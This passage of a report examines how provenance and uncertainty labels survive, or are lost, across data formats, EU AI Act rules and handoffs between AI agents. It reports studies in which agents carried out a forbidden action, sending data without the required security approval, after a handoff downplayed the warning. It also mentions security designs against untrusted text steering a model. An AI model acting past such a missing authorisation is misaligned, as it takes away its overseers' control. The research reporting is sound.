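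Even when read correctly, pLDDT indicates confidence only in local shape. Two parts of a protein can each score 95 while their predicted position relative to each other is highly uncertain. A separate metric, the *predicted aligned error*, measures that uncertainty, but it comes in another file, so a user who downloads only the structure won't have it.

ModelCIF, a newer format, solves the labelling problem. It labels each score by name and records whether the score applies to one amino acid or the whole model. It can also list the software and known structures used in the prediction. Many older programs still read the B-factor column, so AlphaFold's ModelCIF files fill in that column as well as the labelled fields.

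The Protein Data Bank, the world's archive of experimental protein structures, has not accepted purely computed models since 2006. Since 2022, its US website has shown models from AlphaFold and other sources next to the experimental structures. Users can tell computed models from measured structures by their icon and style of identifier, and can exclude them from a search. The site also displays confidence scores, which help users judge which parts of a computed model to rely on.

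### PROV and the medical formats

Most other formats are better at the first of those questions. In PROV, the W3C's data model for provenance, the core of a record for the predicted face would be:

used(prediction, crime_scene_DNA)

wasGeneratedBy(face, prediction)

wasDerivedFrom(face, crime_scene_DNA)

wasAssociatedWith(prediction, Parabon)

A program can follow such statements back through any number of steps and discover that two items share a source, so PROV is well suited to preventing double counting. PROV has no standard field for a probability, a list of alternatives or a test result. Anyone can add a field, but a recipient who sees "confidence = 0.84" still has to find out what it refers to.

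FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7 for exchanging medical records, has a Provenance record based on PROV. It identifies the entry it describes, the people or devices involved, the source material and the time, and it can include a digital signature. HL7 also has a code, AIAST, for information asserted by an AI system. Its project AI Transparency on FHIR combines that code with details of the model and its inputs. A system can attach the code to a whole entry or to part of one. Attaching it to parts of a clinical note would distinguish the sentences the AI wrote from those the doctor rewrote.

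The Provenance record has no field for how likely an entry is to be true, but other parts of FHIR have one. An allergy entry can have the status "unconfirmed", and a risk assessment can include a probability for each outcome. A scribe could therefore store the patient's half-remembered penicillin rash as an unconfirmed allergy, list itself as the author and link to the recording. The vendor decides whether it does, since a record that marks the allergy "confirmed" is also valid.

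DICOM, the standard format for medical images, labels each image ORIGINAL or DERIVED. A derived image is one made from the pixels of other images, so the label doesn't show whether the content was observed or predicted. A synthetic CT made from an MRI is derived, but so is an MRI that a technician has merely enlarged. A model that reconstructs an image from a quarter of the usual measurements works from raw data rather than from another image, so its output can count as original, even if the model has added a false lesion or erased a real one.

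Other DICOM fields are more informative. They can list an image's source images and describe how software changed them, and the optional Synthetic Data field records whether any of the content is artificial. When a program outlines a tumour, it can store a probability for each pixel instead of a yes or no. DICOM has no equivalent standard field for the probability that a reconstruction has preserved the signs of a small stroke.

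### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA, is the main format for photographs, video and audio outside medicine. A file's credentials list the actions and earlier files used to produce it. The software or camera maker signs the list together with a hash of the content, so later changes are detectable.

The description of the source usually comes from a vocabulary maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for news media. Its terms include *digital capture* for an ordinary photograph, *trained algorithmic media* for the output of a generative model, and a composite category for a real picture that such a model has altered. A face predicted from DNA would be trained algorithmic media, and a photograph of a masked face would be composite if a model had filled in the covered part. The composite label applies to the whole picture. C2PA can also record which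 region changed, but this is optional, and without it an examiner could not tell from the credentials that the model generated the chin but not the eyes. The IPTC has added fields for the AI system, its version and the prompt.

None of these fields records how likely the content is to be true. An AI model's reading of a prescription would be marked "made by AI" whether the model was confident or nearly tied between two readings. A pharmacist who treated the mark as a warning would be too suspicious of the confident reading and perhaps not suspicious enough of the near-tie. An authentic photograph can also mislead if its caption names the wrong man, even though its credentials correctly show that a camera took it.

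### Agent protocols

Agents commonly exchange results through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects language models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents assign tasks to one another. In the versions published in 2025, neither has a standard field for the probability that an answer is right, or for whether the answer is an observation or a prediction.

Some existing fields could be mistaken for a measure of confidence. A tool's result in MCP can include a *priority* between 0 and 1, which indicates how important the content is, so 0.9 does not mean 90% confidence. Another field records whether the tool failed, so a tool that works normally but returns the wrong year for a bridge's opening reports no error. In A2A, a task is "completed" when the agent has finished it, whether or not the answer is right.

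Developers can add the missing fields. An MCP tool can declare a structure that its results must follow, which a developer could use to require alternatives, probabilities and a source identifier in each answer. The subagent would then have to return "1931, 60%; 1932, 40%" and the page it used. A2A messages can carry additional data of any kind. But two companies that add such fields separately will probably choose different names and meanings for them, which recreates the problem of the B-factor column.

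| Format | Can it state that a model made the item? | Can it point to the source? | Standard field for how likely the item is to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelCIF | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the name of the score |
| PROV | Yes | Yes | No |
| FHIR | Yes | Yes | Only in some types of entry |
| DICOM | Partly | Yes | Only for some outputs, such as outlines |
| C2PA with IPTC terms | Yes | Yes | No |
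| MCP and A2A | Only in added fields | Partly | No |

### How marks get lost

Most of these records are metadata, information stored next to the content rather than in it. A screenshot saves the colours on the screen in a new file, without the metadata. Copying a sentence from a clinical note into another record usually loses the metadata too. Exporting a DICOM scan as an ordinary image file, as researchers often do to train a model, drops the labels that mark it as original, derived or synthetic. Converting a protein model from ModelCIF to the traditional format keeps the confidence score but removes the score's name.

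A digital signature reveals changes to a picture, because the hash no longer matches, but it doesn't stop someone from removing the whole record. The picture then looks like the many that never had one. Suppose half the images in a collection are AI-generated, and 60% of those have lost their marks or never had any. Of every 100 images, 20 are marked, and 30 of the 80 unmarked ones are also AI-generated. An unmarked image then has a 38% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50% for the whole collection, so the missing mark only modestly reduces suspicion.

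A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, such as small changes to the pixels or a statistical preference for certain words. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing can destroy it. It typically holds little more than an identifier, so a recipient needs access to a database to learn anything else. A text watermark needs a fairly long passage and depends on the choice of words, so it is likely to be lost when a second model summarises the passage in different words. Summarising is also the step in a pipeline most likely to drop a hedge.

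### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to give people a way to detect the marks. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026. Since August, organisations that use AI have also had to visibly label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

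The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code published in June, describes how to comply with the Act. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate in July. Companies that sign the code still have to obey the Act, but regulators will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

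The code generally requires two layers of marking because the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The first layer is signed metadata. IPTC (2026) notes that the code doesn't name a format, but that only C2PA currently fits the description. The second is a watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (word fragments), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A scribe's line about a penicillin allergy would therefore be far too short to need one.

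Signatories must also preserve existing marks, where technically feasible, when their systems turn one piece of content into another. This is the part of the code most relevant to pipelines. A fact-checker looking for a watermark may still have to try each provider's tool in turn, but the code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make the tools work together.

The European Commission (2026) published final guidelines on Article 50 in July, and they leave out many of the handoffs where uncertainty disappears.

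| Output | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| A transcript of a conversation | No |
| A summary of a text | Yes |
| A single word or short string of numbers, such as a dose | No |
| A medical image that a medical device reconstructs | No |
| An agent's message to another agent that no person sees | No |
| An agent's intermediate reasoning | No |
| A picture with a face replaced or substantially changed | Yes |
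| Content from a system that the law authorises for criminal investigations | No |

These exclusions follow from the rule's purpose, which is to help people distinguish AI-generated content from other content and avoid deception. A subagent's reply to an orchestrator does not directly deceive anyone. But if the orchestrator then writes a report for a person, the mark shows that AI wrote the report but not that one of its figures came from a second model's guess. Providers do not have to keep "a full provenance chain", and richer provenance information is optional under the code.

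Some cases are unclear. The guidelines require a mark for substantial changes to a face, but not for sharpening a picture "for enhanced clarity", which they treat as standard editing. Software that enlarges a blurred face from a security camera may do both. The guidelines don't mention clinical notes, but a note written by an AI scribe seems to need a mark because it resembles a summary more than a transcript.

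Under the guidelines, an agent should identify itself as AI to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it uses another AI system's output. It does not have to report how reliable that output is. Even with full compliance, developers would therefore still decide which probabilities, alternatives and test results to record.

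## Do the systems that receive a warning act on it, and what should a model say?

A warning prevents an error only if the system that receives it acts differently. In recent tests, language models responded well to an explicit instruction to stop and to a tool for checking a claim, but poorly to labels such as "unchecked". Some models trusted a source even when the prompt described it as no better than chance.

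### What one confidence score leaves out

In their paper on confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues compared downstream models that received a signal about upstream uncertainty with models that did not. They report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. A second experiment compared how much of the upstream uncertainty different signals preserve.

An agent running on a small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web to answer questions that required combining several facts. The researchers ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers were spread widely across these groups, they labelled the question uncertain. A second program then received the agent's answer, alone or with another signal, and predicted this label.

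| What accompanied the answer | Ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The *internal state*, the set of numbers a network calculates as it chooses its words, preserved the most information, but the experiment does not show that a single number cannot be enough. The uncertainty label was based on one number, the spread of the 20 answers, so passing on that number would have given a perfect result. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. By one threshold in the paper, about 79% of the questions were highly uncertain. If the test used that threshold, a program that always predicted "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the description in words.

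A better argument against relying on one number is that the receiver can't tell from it what to do. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A receiver given a score of 60% would know that something might be wrong, but not that the question is ambiguous. It might then run another search when it should ask the user which composer they meant.

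### Sending the model's internal state

Shi and colleagues therefore propose attaching part of the internal state to the handoff. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, turned this into a working method. The sender passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed piece of its internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates each probability:

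new probability ∝ old probability × exp(change in support)

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponential acts like a likelihood ratio. If a subagent gives 1931 a probability of 60% and 1932 a probability of 40%, and new evidence triples the support for 1932, the weights become 0.6 and 1.2. The probability of 1932 is then 67%.

The table compares LProp with the best of four other methods on each task. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the correct ones.

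| Task | Qwen3-8B: best other method | Qwen3-8B: LProp | Mistral-7B: best other method | Mistral-7B: LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 78.7 | 83.1 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 67.5 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics (MMLU) | 89.2 | 89.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 51.3 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

LProp also processed 61% less text on average than a method that stores written explanations of the doubt and has the model reflect on them. Part of its lead may come from training on examples of each task. But in a separate comparison using Qwen3-8B, the receiver corrected fewer errors when it got only the probabilities or a short text summary than when it also got the internal state.

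The method has serious practical limits. Most commercial models give developers access only to their text output, so developers cannot extract their internal states. The states are also specific to one model. A developer may have to retrain the method after changing models, and a hospital could not simply pass the states from one company's scribe to another company's diagnostic system. People cannot read the states either, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary.

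The method therefore suits a developer who runs the same open model as both sender and receiver. In most other pipelines, the sender has to convey its uncertainty as text or labelled data. It can still pass on the candidate answers and their probabilities, which are the readable part of what LProp transmits.

### How models respond to a doubtful source

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compares models' reactions to a hint with the reaction that probability theory requires. The 2026 paper uses multiple-choice questions with four options. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint favours the named option over any other by a likelihood ratio of

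3r / (1 − r)

A source that is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 7. At 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 10%, the ratio is one third, so the hint should make the hinted option less likely. Qwen and Gemma models moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as at or below chance.

A plain "unchecked" label did not help in a small test of a stronger model. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and allowed it to abstain. The model's only information about the item was a record that looked like a database search result. In some trials, the record had ten extra fields, including the status "unchecked" and two cautions.

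| Record about the item | Model gave the false code when the record was wrong | Model gave the right code when the record was right |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |

The warning made the model abstain more often, but mainly when the record was right. The test had few trials and added ten fields at once, so it does not show that such labels are always useless. The rate for unmarked records also fell to 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In a later version of the task, the model gave the false code in all 60 trials when the record was ordinary text that the prompt had told it to inspect, so the record's appearance was not essential.

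The model did much better in a separate run where it had a tool that looked up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. The tool always worked and using it had no downside, so this result is a best case.

Repetition can outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Most models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media accounts. When the researchers showed the same social media account's table twice, all the models switched to preferring that account over the government source.

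That repetition shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Naming a second account that agreed, without repeating the table, shifted them by only 6 points. The models double-counted the evidence, responding more to reading the same text twice than to learning that another source supported it. Telling them to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Retraining one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

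Models also have trouble judging which sources to trust. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which their accuracy at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones was close to chance, and they relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Turkish verb endings can indicate whether a speaker witnessed an event or heard about it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) found that the trustworthiness of the source had a weak, absent or unstable effect on how most models used these endings.

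### Text that a model wrote

Language models react to the label "AI-generated", sometimes too strongly. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked both people and 13 models to compare pairs of short passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and choose which better matched a given style.

| Labels on the passages | Models chose GPT-4's passage | People chose GPT-4's passage |
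|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in each condition, so the label alone caused the change. A model that treats AI authorship as a flaw might reject a well-tested prediction along with a wild guess. But style is a matter of taste, and the result may not apply to factual claims.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments about the same regardless of who they were told had written them. People rated faulty arguments 3.35 out of 5 when told that a human wrote them and 2.53 when told that an AI did. Ignoring the label is reasonable here, because a reader can check an argument's logic from its text. But a reader can't tell from the text "15 mg" whether a doctor wrote it or a model guessed it.

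Without a label, models may favour machine-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed a later version of the experiment. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

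Żatuchin found no sign that models preferred their own text to other models' text. The estimated difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. Using another company's model as the receiver would therefore not remove the shared preference. These models are now old, and choosing a product is different from believing a claim, but the result is a reason not to trust a summary more because it is polished.

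People also need more than an "AI" label. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that such a label worked as a general warning, but readers were better at telling true content from false when they saw an indicator of how much evidence supported a text.

### Warnings that say what must not happen

A system can understand a warning and still disregard it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must send a summary to a supplier before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

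The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened a warning in this way, and ran each one twice with different repairs.

| Repair | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 85.2% |
| Added the order to stop, the missing condition, who can resolve it and a safe alternative | 0% |
| Added all of these except the order to stop | 7.0% |
| Left the handoff alone, but told the agent to check for authorisation | 1.6% |

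In a related test, adding only the order to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the missing condition reduced them to 73.4%. A sender should therefore state both what is uncertain and what the receiver must not do yet.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. The agent's standing instructions made explicit blocks binding and caveats non-binding, so when it ignored a caveat it was partly following instructions. The test could not measure how often such orders would hold up legitimate work, because every task contained a real reason to stop. Telling the agent to check for authorisation also leaves the handoff unchanged, so another agent that received the same message without that instruction could make the original mistake.

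### Enforcing a label in software

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. In *information-flow control*, software attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before it allows an action. When a program combines inputs, the result gets the label of the least trusted one.

In the smudged prescription example, the software would label the dose "predicted", and a risk estimate that a drug-interaction program calculated from that dose would get the same label. A dispensing system that accepts only confirmed doses would refuse the order until somebody checked with the doctor, however certain the model was. This works only if the model cannot change the labels itself.

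These labels spread quickly because anything a language model writes after reading one unverified page might depend on that page, so a strict system would have to label all of it unverified. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, limit the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions and storing it in labelled variables. Both were designed for security, but deliberately planted falsehoods pass through the same handoffs as honest mistakes.

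Enforcement causes delays. If the transcription model reads 70 of 100 such prescriptions correctly, the rule prevents 30 wrong doses but also delays 70 correct ones. The developer could release any reading with a probability above 99%, but unlike the strict rule, this would depend on the model's calibration. Enforcement also fails if the first label is wrong, for example if a scribe's software marks an inferred dose as confirmed. It is therefore best reserved for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

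### What the sending model should say

Most handoffs will not have such enforcement, so the wording of the message matters. Here is a poor one for the prescription:

> Dose: 15 mg. Note: image quality was poor.

The note does not tell the pharmacist which part was hard to read or what else it might say. It is also separate from the dose, so a model that summarises the message may drop it. A better message would be:

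> The dose is 15 mg (70%) or 75 mg (30%). The prescription (image 0412) shows a smudged digit, which a model inferred, followed by a clear 5. Do not dispense until the doctor confirms the dose. The percentages were accurate in a test on 400 similar prescriptions.

This message separates what is visible in the image from what the model inferred. The uncertainty is part of the claim, so a summary that keeps only the first sentence still includes both doses. The message also identifies the original and specifies what must happen before anyone acts. Like reporting traits one at a time instead of drawing a face, this format makes it harder to mistake a guess for an observation.

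The sender should mention serious alternatives even when its preferred answer has a good citation. *GenProve* (2026), which describes a method for linking each generated sentence to its evidence, warns that such links can make readers trust an answer too much, even though the answer may leave out evidence against its claim.

Some formats have no place to record uncertainty. If a form accepts only a single dose and has no "unconfirmed" status, the model should leave the field empty and refer the case to a person.

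### What the receiving model should do

The receiver should ask for the original whenever a mistake would matter and the original is available. For the prescription, that means opening image 0412 or contacting the doctor. Asking the sending model whether it is sure would provide much less information, since that model would be judging the same smudged digit again.

If a second message also gives the dose as 15 mg, the receiver should check whether both messages come from image 0412 before treating the second as confirmation. If the second message's origin is unknown, the receiver should give it little weight.

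The receiver should also keep the sender's uncertainty in its own output. For the patient who takes a second drug, it could write "the risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure is 2% if the dose is 15 mg and 40% if it is 75 mg". It should change the probabilities of the two doses only if it gets new evidence, such as the doctor's answer.

### The cost of warning too often

A model could follow all this advice and still be unhelpful if it attached a warning to every claim. Suppose it makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a person has time to check 20. If every claim carries a warning, the person has to choose at random and will find about 2 errors. If the model flags only 20 claims, including 8 of the wrong ones, the person will find all 8. The 80 unflagged claims will contain 2 errors, an error rate of 2.5%.

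How much doubt deserves a warning depends on what the receiver will do with the output. If a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as the inconvenience of phoning the doctor, and the call would always catch the mistake, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. A program that only files prescriptions by patient name does not need the dose. The sender often has no information about how others will use its output, so it should store the probabilities as data even when they seem too small to mention. It can then reserve written warnings for doubts that could plausibly change a decision.

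Selective warnings work only if the model's confidence is informative. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' hedging words did not consistently match their confidence, so "probably" may mean different things in two messages from the same model. A percentage is easier to test against results, but it can make a guess look like a measurement. If nobody has tested the model's percentages on similar cases, the message should say so.
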